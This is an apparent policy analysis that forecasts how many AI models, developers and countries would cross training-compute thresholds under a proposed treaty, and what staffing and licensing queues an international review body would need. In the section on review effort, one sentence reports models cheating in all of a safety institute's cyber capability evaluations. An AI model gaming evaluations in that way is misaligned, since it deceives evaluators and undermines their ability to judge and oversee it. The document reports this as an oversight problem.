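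There is better information on how much hardware the developers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five companies at the end of 2025 as an equivalent number of H100 chips. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years. The last column of the next table converts each company's median estimate into the FLOP it could use for final training runs in a year. The conversion assumes that half of the capacity goes to research and development, as at OpenAI in 2025, that a tenth of that half goes to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, and that chips achieve 40% of their peak speed.

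| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Final training runs per year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 1.1×10^27 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 9.9×10^26 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 7.4×10^26 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 6.2×10^26 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 3.8×10^26 |
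| Total | 6,127,000 | | 3.8×10^27 |

The last column is a rough guide. Grok 4 alone used about 5×10^26 FLOP, more than the table shows for SpaceXAI in a whole year, so SpaceXAI must have spent a larger share of its compute on final runs than OpenAI did.

If all five companies quadrupled their capacity during 2026, their average capacity over the year would be about twice the December 2025 figure, and their final runs could total about 8×10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI expects fourfold growth for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the other three may grow more slowly. The formula that approximates Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 7.6×10^27 FLOP for all developers in 2026, and Epoch AI's median scenario implies about 1.25×10^28 at its start-of-year level. Fourfold growth would therefore provide enough hardware for Kumar and Manning's forecast, but Epoch AI's median would require the five companies to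 use a larger share of their capacity for final runs or other developers to supply the rest.

Other developers have enough chips to train models at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A 10^26 FLOP training run needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed, a tiny fraction of the remaining compute. The number of models above this threshold therefore depends less on chip supply than on how developers choose to use their chips.

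The later years of the forecasts depend on whether the leading companies can keep increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world's total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's median scenario, in which training compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, therefore looks harder to sustain towards the end of the decade than in 2026.

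### What outsiders can still check

According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations for several of their largest models. Compute estimates depend on much of this information. Epoch AI imputes some missing compute figures from benchmark scores, but it excludes reasoning models.

Perplexity may eventually give outsiders another way to estimate a model's compute. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable, thezvi explains, because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If several companies published both a score and a FLOP total, researchers could fit a curve and use it to estimate the compute of models that have only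 a published score. But better algorithms and data also lower perplexity, so the curve would shift every year. The existing chart may also be flawed, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and admits that its evaluation text is small.

In mid-2025, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP was at or slightly above forecast, and nobody has published a later count that could extend the comparison.

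The number of models above 10^26 is probably running below both median forecasts. Seven models in the table are or might be above the threshold: Grok-3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-6 Astra, Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5. Even if all seven are, it would take 17 more from other developers and OpenAI's remaining models to reach Kumar and Manning's median of 24 by the end of 2026, and about 23 more to reach Epoch AI's median. Five more would reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval, and three more would reach the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developers could plausibly have trained that many between them without publishing compute figures.

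The count is most likely in the lower half of both forecasts' ranges, but public information doesn't rule out a count near the medians or below 10. Anthropic's statement is the strongest evidence for a low count, because it covers models that a forecaster would otherwise have presumed to be above the threshold. Similar statements from OpenAI and Google would narrow the range more than another year of press reports about their data centres.

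## How many developers and countries the models belong to

A treaty places duties on organisations and states, so negotiators also need to know who makes the models above a threshold. Neither forecast includes the future number of developers. Epoch AI calls projecting it a priority for future work because it would show how competitive AI development is likely to become. The best starting point is Epoch AI's June 2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which anyone can sort by developer and home country.

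### Developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025

Twelve developers in four countries made the 33 models.

| Developer | Country | Models | Highest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4×10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0×10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5×10^26 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6×10^26 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2×10^25 |
| Inflection AI | United States | 2 | 1.0×10^25 |
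| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8×10^25 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | 2 | 3.6×10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5×10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1×10^25 |
| Mistral AI | France | 2 | 2.1×10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1×10^25 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, or 58%. American developers made 26 and Chinese developers made 4, so a treaty between the United States and China alone would have covered 30 of the models and 10 of the 12 developers.

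The number of developers is less uncertain than the number of models, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to count. If o1 and o3 are treated as versions of GPT-4o, and video generators such as Sora and Veo are excluded, the list shrinks from 33 models to 28 but still has 12 developers. Epoch AI has no high-precision estimate for any of the 19 models from the three leading companies, but there is little doubt that each company has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

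The doubtful cases are the developers with one or two models near the threshold. Aramco's place depends on a single estimate of 1.1×10^25, which gives it about a 56% chance of being above the threshold. The same calculation gives Mistral Large 2 about an 87% chance. Without Aramco and Mistral, the list would have ten developers in two countries, so the country count is much less certain than the developer count.

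The list may be missing some developers. Epoch AI reviewed the releases of seven companies in full, and all of them except Microsoft are on the list. The other six developers on the list did not get a full review. Epoch AI's 22 doubtful models include Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, which would be a thirteenth developer if Kling were counted.

Two models on the list have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and both developers are in the same country. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, so xAI was the only developer that had clearly passed 10^26 FLOP.

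### Developers that have probably crossed 10^25 since

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs far less hardware than the largest runs. The next table shows how many H100 chips a run would need to finish in 100 days at 40% of peak speed, and what they would cost at $34,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for 2023.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100 chips | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | $10 million |
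| 10^25 | 2,900 | $100 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | $1 billion |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | $10 billion |

Renting chips for one training run is cheaper than buying them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) puts the cost of training a model on the scale of 10^25 FLOP at tens of millions of dollars, which many companies and most rich governments could pay.

Alibaba and Microsoft have very probably joined the twelve. Alibaba used 7.9×10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5-72B, so a run 27% larger would have reached 10^25, and Stanford HAI includes Alibaba's later Qwen3-Max among the leading Chinese models on a chart of training compute. Microsoft's MAI-2 base model predicts text about as well as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be hard to achieve with less compute than GPT-4 used.

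DeepSeek is a likely third, since it would have needed a little over three times the compute of its V3 model to cross the threshold. Moonshot and MiniMax, two Chinese start-ups, released five notable models between them in 2025. Amazon may also have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI knows little about Amazon's internal AI work but thinks the company could have a great deal of compute. With Kuaishou, that makes 14 probable developers and five possible ones.

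Benchmark scores can't settle these cases. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about as capable at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Z.ai may have reached that level with much less compute than the leaders used, because algorithms improve every year.

The growth in models gives a rough check on the range of 14 to 19 developers. Epoch AI saw about two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP in 2024. At that pace, the total would have grown from 33 in June 2025 to 67 in November 2026. The formula that approximates Kumar and Manning's forecast also gives 67 for the end of 2026. In June 2025, 12 developers had made the 33 models, an average of 2.75 each. At the same average, 67 models would mean about 24 developers, or fewer if the same firms had made most of the new models.

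### State-backed programmes and smaller countries

Governments have helped put two Gulf states near or above these thresholds. The Saudi state controls Aramco. In the United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon-180B with 3.8×10^24 FLOP. According to Rahman and colleagues, it was the largest model that anyone could download in early 2024. Training with 2.7 times as much compute would have passed 10^25 FLOP.

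South Korea produced five notable models in 2025, the most after the United States (50) and China (30). LG AI Research made four notable models that year. No public estimate places a Korean model above 10^25 FLOP. Stanford HAI's chart for 2025 shows one notable model each for France, Canada, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. India and Japan are not on the chart, but it covers only selected places.

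Japan, India and South Korea could all afford the 3,000 or so chips needed, so they have no models above 10^25 FLOP so far because of priorities and skills more than cost. A single large training run by a government programme in any of them would add a developer and a country to those covered.

Another indication is which companies consider themselves developers of powerful models. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists twelve companies that have published one. Six of them have no model on Epoch AI's list: Microsoft, Amazon, the American start-up Magic, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Adding these six to the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list makes 18 developers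 in seven countries. Some of the six may never have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, so a treaty might not cover all 18.

### Developers above 10^26 FLOP

The public evidence for models above 10^26 FLOP still points only to American companies. xAI has passed the threshold with Grok-3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI has presumably done so with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may have passed it with Claude Opus 4 or one of its largest 2026 models, although most of its models that year did not.

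Google, Meta and Microsoft could also be above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory each had dozens of times as many chips as a training run of that size needs. That makes between two and six developers above the threshold, all in the United States.

Chinese companies have less money for such runs. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. But Alibaba and ByteDance also have large incomes from shopping and advertising, and either could afford $1 billion of chips, though US export controls make them harder to obtain. A Chinese developer above 10^26 would matter a great deal for a treaty, because the threshold would then apply to companies in both China and the United States, rather than only the United States.

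### Developers above 10^24 FLOP

At 10^24 FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs, the data are too sparse for a full count. Known estimates add at least four developers to the twelve: Alibaba, DeepSeek, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and the Chinese start-up 01.AI, whose Yi Lightning used just under 10^25 FLOP. That makes at least 16 developers in five countries.

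The true number of developers is higher. About 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, which implies about 36 developers at an average of 2.75 models each. Small developers often make only one or two large models, which would raise this estimate, but the leading companies also made many models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, which would lower it.

The best evidence on countries comes from models above 10^23 FLOP. By April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 such models from 18 countries. American organisations made 43, Chinese ones 19 and British ones 6. Developers in other countries made 10, and teams spanning several countries made 3. Companies made 71 of the 81 on their own.

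Since then, the split between the United States and China has become less clear. Epoch AI's summary of a country chart that runs to September 2025 says that over half of the models above 10^23 FLOP came from the United States and a quarter from China. The chart's numbers don't fit that summary well. They appear to be stacked totals, and subtracting each layer from the next gives about 169 models from China alone, 151 from the United States alone, 63 from international teams, 61 from other single countries, and a small remainder from the United Kingdom. Even counting every international model as American, the United States would have slightly less than half.

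| Models | Date | United States | China | Both countries' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP, confirmed | April 2024 | 43 of 81 | 19 of 81 | 77% |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, from the chart data | September 2025 | 151 of about 450 | 169 of about 450 | 71% |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | June 2025 | 26 of 33 | 4 of 33 | 91% |

The chart probably includes models whose compute Epoch AI could not confirm, so its totals are not strictly comparable with the 81. But in both rows for 10^23, the two countries have a smaller share than at 10^25. A treaty with a lower threshold would therefore need more members to cover the same share of models.

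The United States and China account for a larger share of training compute than of models. Poleg (2026), in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models by country and found that these two countries account for nearly all of it. The models from other countries are numerous but small.

### A projection of developers for 2028

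With two assumptions, the forecasts of model counts give rough numbers of developers. These numbers are illustrative, and neither Kumar and Manning nor Epoch AI has published such a projection.

The simpler assumption is that the average number of models per developer stays at 2.75, so the number of developers grows as fast as the number of models.

The alternative is that established firms make a growing share of new models. The record above 10^25 FLOP supports this. At the end of 2023, the list had four models (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra) from three developers, or 1.3 each. By June 2025 the number of models had risen about eightfold, but the number of developers had only quadrupled. A curve through these two points is:

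developers ≈ 12 × (models / 33)^0.66

Under this rule, the number of developers grows by about 58% each time the number of models doubles. The next table applies both assumptions to forecasts for the end of 2028.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models by the end of 2028 | Developers at 2.75 models each | Developers if established firms release more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 400 (extended from current counts) | 145 | 62 |
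| 10^25 | 165 (Kumar and Manning) | 60 | 35 |
| 10^26 | 81 (Kumar and Manning) | 29 | 22 |
| 10^26 | 137 (interpolated from Epoch AI) | 50 | 31 |
| 10^27 | 27 (Kumar and Manning) | 10 | 11 |

The two assumptions give nearly the same result at 10^27, because 27 models is close to the 33 in the original tally. At 10^24, their results differ by more than a factor of two.

The lower column looks more realistic. Epoch AI calculates that a laboratory with a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so the leading companies can add models above 10^25 whenever they choose. In 2025, the 20 organisations on Stanford HAI's chart released an average of 4.5 notable models each. Tuned versions inflate that average, but it covers only one year, while the projection covers all years to 2028. Even the lower column may be too high at 10^26, where the public record has up to seven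 models from three developers and the curve would give four developers.

All of these numbers are cumulative, so they include developers that have stopped training large models. For example, Inflection AI's two models still count, although its founders and most of its staff left for Microsoft in 2024. A licensing system would apply only to active developers, but rules on existing models might still need somebody to be responsible for Inflection's.

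### Countries in 2028

The number of countries depends on how far the threshold lies below the frontier. In the formula that approximates Kumar and Manning's forecast, the largest run of 2028 uses 2×10^28 FLOP, which is 20 times a threshold of 10^27. The same ratio in June 2025 gives a threshold of 2.3×10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of the compute used for Grok-3, the largest run at the time. Seven developers in two countries had models estimated to be above that: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, ByteDance and Zhipu. If compute is distributed across developers in 2028 as it was in 2025, a ban at 10^27 would affect about seven developers in the United States and China, slightly fewer than in the table above.

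The same reasoning gives many more countries at lower thresholds. In early 2024, models above 10^23 came from 18 countries, and 10^23 was 1/500 of the largest run. A threshold of 10^25 would be 1/2,000 of the largest run in 2028, so a treaty that used it might have to deal with developers in 18 or more countries by the end of that year. At 10^26, which would be 1/200 of the largest run, the number would be somewhere between the 4 countries of June 2025 and 18, perhaps around ten.

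These are probably overestimates, because cost matters as well as distance from the frontier. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 100 times as much compute as one of 10^23, and if compute per dollar keeps growing 1.3-fold a year, the larger run would cost about 30 times as much at the end of 2028 as the smaller one did in early 2024. A university could pay for the smaller run but seldom for the larger one. National programmes could offset this, since governments often value having their own model more than its commercial return.

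### How many firms can train at the very top

The largest model share limits how many firms can be at the frontier. At a share of 0.5, at most two firms can match the year's biggest run, and at 0.05, at most twenty can. The recorded share for 2023 was 0.37, which allows at most two firms. The share of 0.158 that fits Kumar and Manning's median allows at most six.

Several estimates suggest that the largest model uses about a fifth of all training compute, so at most five firms could train a model that large. The real number would be lower, because five such runs would leave no compute for any other model. At the same share, up to nine firms could train models with at least half as much compute as the largest.

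The discussion post *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* reached a similar number from hardware costs. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the only five companies that had frontier training compute and were trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. A frontier training cluster in 2024 had 100,000 H100 chips and cost $5 billion to $7 billion. A similar number of newer chips cost $7 billion to $11 billion in 2025. The post argued that companies without impressive AI achievements could no longer raise that much money.

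It forecast that Google and OpenAI would stay in the group in 2026 and that the other three plausibly would too. Since then, xAI has agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its second site. xAI is expanding the second site, so it may well remain at the frontier, but the deal shows that a company can move compute to a rival.

Epoch AI expects Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's compute over the next few years. If they do, the number of firms at the top could fall to two or three while the number above any fixed threshold keeps rising. A treaty aimed at the most powerful models would then apply to a handful of American companies, while one with a fixed threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would apply to dozens of developers.

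### Official estimates and revenue tests

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and very large computing clusters. It estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. No model was publicly known to have passed 10^26 FLOP at the time, so most of the companies counted must have had big clusters or plans for big runs. The department never put the rule into force.

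Some laws add a revenue test to spare small companies. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The test makes little difference at 10^26 FLOP because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, all earn far more than $500 million.

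A treaty that applied the same revenue test at 10^25 would cover 9 of the 12 developers in the June 2025 tally, and 27 models. The other three, Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu, almost certainly had less than $500 million in revenue in 2025. France would drop out, but Saudi Arabia would stay because Aramco's oil revenue puts it above the cutoff.

If the test counted only revenue from AI, it would exclude Aramco and might cover only some of the Chinese developers. Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $30 billion by the end of March 2026. A tenth of that, split evenly among China's six leading firms, would be $500 million each. Their average is higher because the 10% comparison also includes OpenAI's revenue, but some of the six could still fall below the revenue threshold.

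A revenue test also misses well-funded start-ups. A new company could raise $1 billion from investors and buy enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP before it had any sales. There would be little reason to exempt it from a treaty on dangerous models. Total spending on compute would be a better test of size, though harder for outsiders to check.

### Which country a model belongs to

Researchers use different rules to assign models to countries when a developer has staff in more than one. The most important case is Google DeepMind, which has staff in the United States and the United Kingdom. Rahman and colleagues counted DeepMind's models as British until it merged with Google's other AI team in April 2023, and as multinational afterwards. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where one of its authors works, while Poleg divides the model's compute among the countries.

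The next table applies each rule to Google's six models on the June 2025 list, assuming that people in both countries worked on all six and that a divided model counts as half a model for each country.

| Rule | United States | United Kingdom | Multinational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent company's headquarters | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate multinational group | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Full credit for each country | 26 | 6 | 0 |
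| Equal division | 23 | 3 | 0 |

The two rules that give the United Kingdom a share raise the number of countries from four to five. The effect is larger at low thresholds. Epoch AI credits the United Kingdom with 42 models above 10^23 FLOP, but its chart data imply that fewer than ten were purely British by the end of 2024.

Joint projects create a similar problem for counting developers. Rahman and colleagues list a model made by several organisations under each of them, which is reasonable for measuring activity. A treaty would need one organisation to hold the licence. Otherwise, the regulator could receive two applications for one training run, or none. Mergers reduce the count. Google and DeepMind, for example, were separate developers in the 2024 tally and are now one.

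### Developers and data-centre hosts

A treaty could also put duties on whoever operates the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. Epoch AI's estimates of chip use cover five developers, including Google, so adding the other four hosts would bring the total to nine organisations. Microsoft may also count as a developer.

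The country where a model is trained can differ from the developer's home country. Suppose a French company trained a model with 2×10^25 FLOP in an American cloud provider's data centre in Norway. A treaty based on the developer's home country would make France responsible for licensing the run, while one based on the location of the chips would make Norway responsible. The United States might also claim authority over the provider. The EU AI Act instead applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

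If models were counted by where they are trained, the United States would still have the most work to do under the treaty. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres there, more than ten times as many as in any other country, although most of them do not train large AI models. Counting by location would matter more for countries that have data centres but no large developers. A treaty based only on developers' home countries would give these countries no duties, so a company could avoid a ban by training its model there.

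## What the counts imply for an international body's workload

The number of developers and countries determines whom an international body deals with. Its workload depends more on how many new models arrive each year and how closely it has to examine each one. Kumar and Manning publish cumulative counts, so the number of new models in a year is the difference between that year's median and the previous year's.

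| Year | New above 10^25 FLOP | New above 10^26 FLOP | New above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 2 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 8 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 17 |

The difference between two years' medians only approximates the median gain, because the simulation in the middle one year need not be in the middle the next. Suppose three simulations have 40, 47 and 60 models above a threshold at the end of 2027, and 81, 62 and 100 a year later. The medians are 47 and 81, which differ by 34. But the simulations gained 41, 15 and 40 models, so the median gain is 40.

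The body would also have to plan for years busier than the median. The count above 10^25 rises by 105 in 2028 at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and by 27 at the 5th. Epoch AI's median for new models above 10^26 in 2027 is more than twice the figure in the table, though the releases known so far suggest that fewer than 17 will cross that threshold in 2026.

Kumar and Manning caution that their counts may overstate the work of national regulators, because EU and US rules would not apply to models that a developer trains and offers only elsewhere, for example in China. A worldwide treaty would cover those models too, so the full count better reflects an international body's workload than the EU's.

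### A staffing formula

The number of reviewers the body needs is roughly:

reviewers = (N × F + U × M) / W

N is the number of new models in the year, and F is the number of working days a first review takes. U is the number of older models still in use, and M is the number of days a year that reviewers spend monitoring each of them. W is the number of days one reviewer can work in a year, set here at 200.

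The examples below assume that the body monitors a model for two calendar years after the year it arrives. In 2028 it would monitor the models that arrived in 2026 and 2027, of which there are 72 above 10^25 FLOP and 40 above 10^26. Models with published parameters can stay in use much longer, so these values of U may be too low.

### How much work a review takes

Three public bodies that examine advanced models give some evidence on F. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests models before and after release, reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute evaluated over 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, or about 14 a year. If its technical staff had done nothing else, each model would have taken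 about seven staff-years. The true figure is lower, because the institute also does research on safeguards, alignment and other subjects, and it probably had fewer staff in its early years.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about 17 a year if the count started in early 2024.

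The announcement gives no staff number, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. A third of 100 would be 33 people, or about two staff-years per evaluation if they worked only on evaluations. This estimate is rough because the comparison may include non-technical staff and CAISI may have evaluated some models more than once.

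The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the evaluation unit. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, so 40 people could spend about half a staff-year on each in a year.

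At 200 days per staff-year, the three cases give 100 days (EU, low), 400 days (US, middle) and 1,400 days (UK, high) for a first review. None of these is a measured review time, and the values for yearly monitoring (20, 50 and 200 days) are only illustrative.

| | Low effort | Middle effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days per first review | 100 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Days of monitoring per model a year | 20 | 50 | 200 |
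| Reviewers for models above 10^25, 2027 | 25 | 94 | 334 |
| Reviewers for models above 10^25, 2028 | 31 | 114 | 408 |
| Reviewers for models above 10^26, 2027 | 14 | 52 | 185 |
| Reviewers for models above 10^26, 2028 | 21 | 78 | 278 |

In the middle case, for example, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would require (48 × 400 + 72 × 50) / 200 = 114 reviewers in 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce that by only about a third, to 78, because 34 of the 48 new models are also above the higher threshold. Review depth matters far more, since the high case needs about 13 times as many reviewers as the low one.

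A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for EU supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than the international body would need in 2028 in the middle case, but the EU's rules also cover many models below 10^25 FLOP.

Money would probably not be the main obstacle. The UK institute's budget is about £660,000 per technical employee, including research grants and other costs. At that rate, 114 reviewers would cost about £75 million a year and 408 would cost about £270 million. By comparison, the chips for a single training run of 10^26 FLOP cost around $1 billion.

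Governments have been willing to spend much less than that. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer gives $15 million for the year because it includes half of a two-year loan.

Some evidence suggests that a better-staffed evaluator finds more problems. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. But CAISI may have found problems that were never made public, because in June 2026 the US administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

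Each review will probably take more work over time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, so evaluators have to keep writing harder tests. In cyber security, models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to 50% by late 2025. In July 2026 the institute also reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators also have to check how a model got its score.

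### Notices

A rule that only requires developers to notify the body creates little work. If a reviewer needed five days to read each notice and follow up on any gaps, the 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would take 240 working days, slightly more than one reviewer works in a year.

The EU's first formal requests for information show that a small office can do this kind of paperwork quickly. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent them on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. It sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In another set, it asked developers, including makers of some of the most advanced models, about safety and security. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

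An international body could combine notices with a few full reviews in the same way. If it examined one in five of the 48 models at the middle effort of 400 days each, it would need about 19 reviewers for those models and one or two for the notices. Full first reviews of all 48 would take 96 reviewers. The body could also choose when to do the reviews, since developers would not have to wait for an answer.

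Reducing the workload this way would weaken oversight. The body would receive a notice only if the developer sent one, and if it examined one in five models, a dangerous model would have an 80% chance of escaping full review unless its notice raised suspicion.

### Licences and queues

Under a licensing rule, the developer cannot begin training until the body decides. According to Belfield, an application might include evidence of the model's expected capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. He argues that the extra burden on a developer would be small because companies already do much of this planning. That may be true of the paperwork, but the delay could be a larger burden.

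In one cost estimate, Epoch AI assumes that AI hardware loses 36% of its value each year. At that rate, the $1 billion cluster for a run of 10^26 FLOP would lose about $30 million for every month it stood idle. A developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work while it waited.

A simple queue shows how long the wait could be. Suppose that one team takes a month on average to decide an application, so it can decide 12 a year. Applications arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies widely. The average wait before the team starts on a new application is then:

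average wait = u / (1 − u) × average time per decision

Here u is the fraction of the team's capacity in use. With 6 applications a year, u is one half and the average wait is one month.

| Applications a year | Capacity in use | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 1 month |
| 9 | 75% | 3 months |
| 10 | 83% | 5 months |
| 11 | 92% | 11 months |

Going from 9 applications a year to 11 raises the workload by less than a quarter but makes the wait almost four times as long. The team cannot save spare time from a quiet month for a busy one. When several applications arrive together, a team with almost no slack takes a long time to clear the backlog, and more arrive in the meantime. At 12 or more a year, the backlog would keep growing. The wait times are long-run averages, and a queue close to full capacity can take years to reach them.

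Several teams sharing one queue do better, because an application waits only when every team is busy. In the middle case, a first review takes 400 working days, so a team of eight could finish one in 50 days and decide four a year. The 34 applications above 10^26 FLOP in 2028 would keep 8.5 teams fully busy. The standard formula for a queue with several teams gives these average waits:

| Teams of eight | Reviewers | Capacity in use | Average wait before the review starts |
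|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 72 | 94% | 21 weeks |
| 10 | 80 | 85% | 5 weeks |
| 12 | 96 | 71% | less than a week |

The staffing formula gives 68 people for these 34 first reviews, with no spare capacity. To start reviews promptly, a licensing body would need about 40% more staff. Even with twelve teams, a developer would have to wait another ten weeks for the review itself, unless it applied before its chips were ready.

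The body's workload would be heaviest at the start of a treaty. If a licence requirement covered existing models above 10^25 FLOP from the beginning of 2027, the body would have to review about 77 models. At 400 staff-days each, the reviews would take 154 staff-years, or over a year and a half for the 94 reviewers in the middle case for 2027. Negotiators could avoid this backlog by requiring only a notice for models released before the treaty.

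### Licences with a cap

Two of the proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP and ban runs above 10^27. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, 138 models would lie between these thresholds by the end of 2028 (165 minus 27). Many would predate the treaty, so the number of new models each year is a better guide to the licensing work: 30 in 2026, 32 in 2027 and 31 in 2028.

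The number stays level because, as the largest runs grow, as many models move above this range as enter it from below. The formula that approximates Kumar and Manning's forecast gives about 29 new models a year (ln(100) / 0.158) between any two thresholds a factor of 100 apart, as long as the largest run exceeds the higher one. At the middle effort, the body would need about 78 reviewers in 2028 for the models in this range, compared with 114 for all models above 10^25.

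This assumes that developers who planned to exceed the cap would cancel those runs. In the formula, models above 10^27 FLOP use about 95% of the training compute in 2028, or 1.2×10^29 FLOP. That is enough for about 120 runs just below the cap. Developers would more likely use much of it for experiments, post-training and serving customers. But even if only a quarter went to runs just below the cap, the body would receive about 30 extra applications a year, twice as many as forecast.

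The body would also have to check that nobody exceeds the cap. A developer with a licence for a run of 9×10^26 FLOP could easily continue past 10^27, so inspectors would need compute records until the run ended. This work would grow with the number and length of runs in progress, and a single review before training could not replace it.

### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

The ban that Scher and colleagues propose would stop perhaps 130 new models in 2028. This estimate is about twice the formula's figure because the formula has missed about half of the models at this threshold. The body would review only the few models whose developers applied for an exemption.

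Most of the international body's work would concern training runs below the ban, where every run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. The number of confirmed and possible models above 10^23 FLOP has grown by roughly 150 to 200 a year since 2024. The count has roughly tripled with each tenfold drop in the threshold, so perhaps 500 models a year would exceed 10^22 FLOP. That estimate includes some models above the ban, but it leaves out unreleased models.

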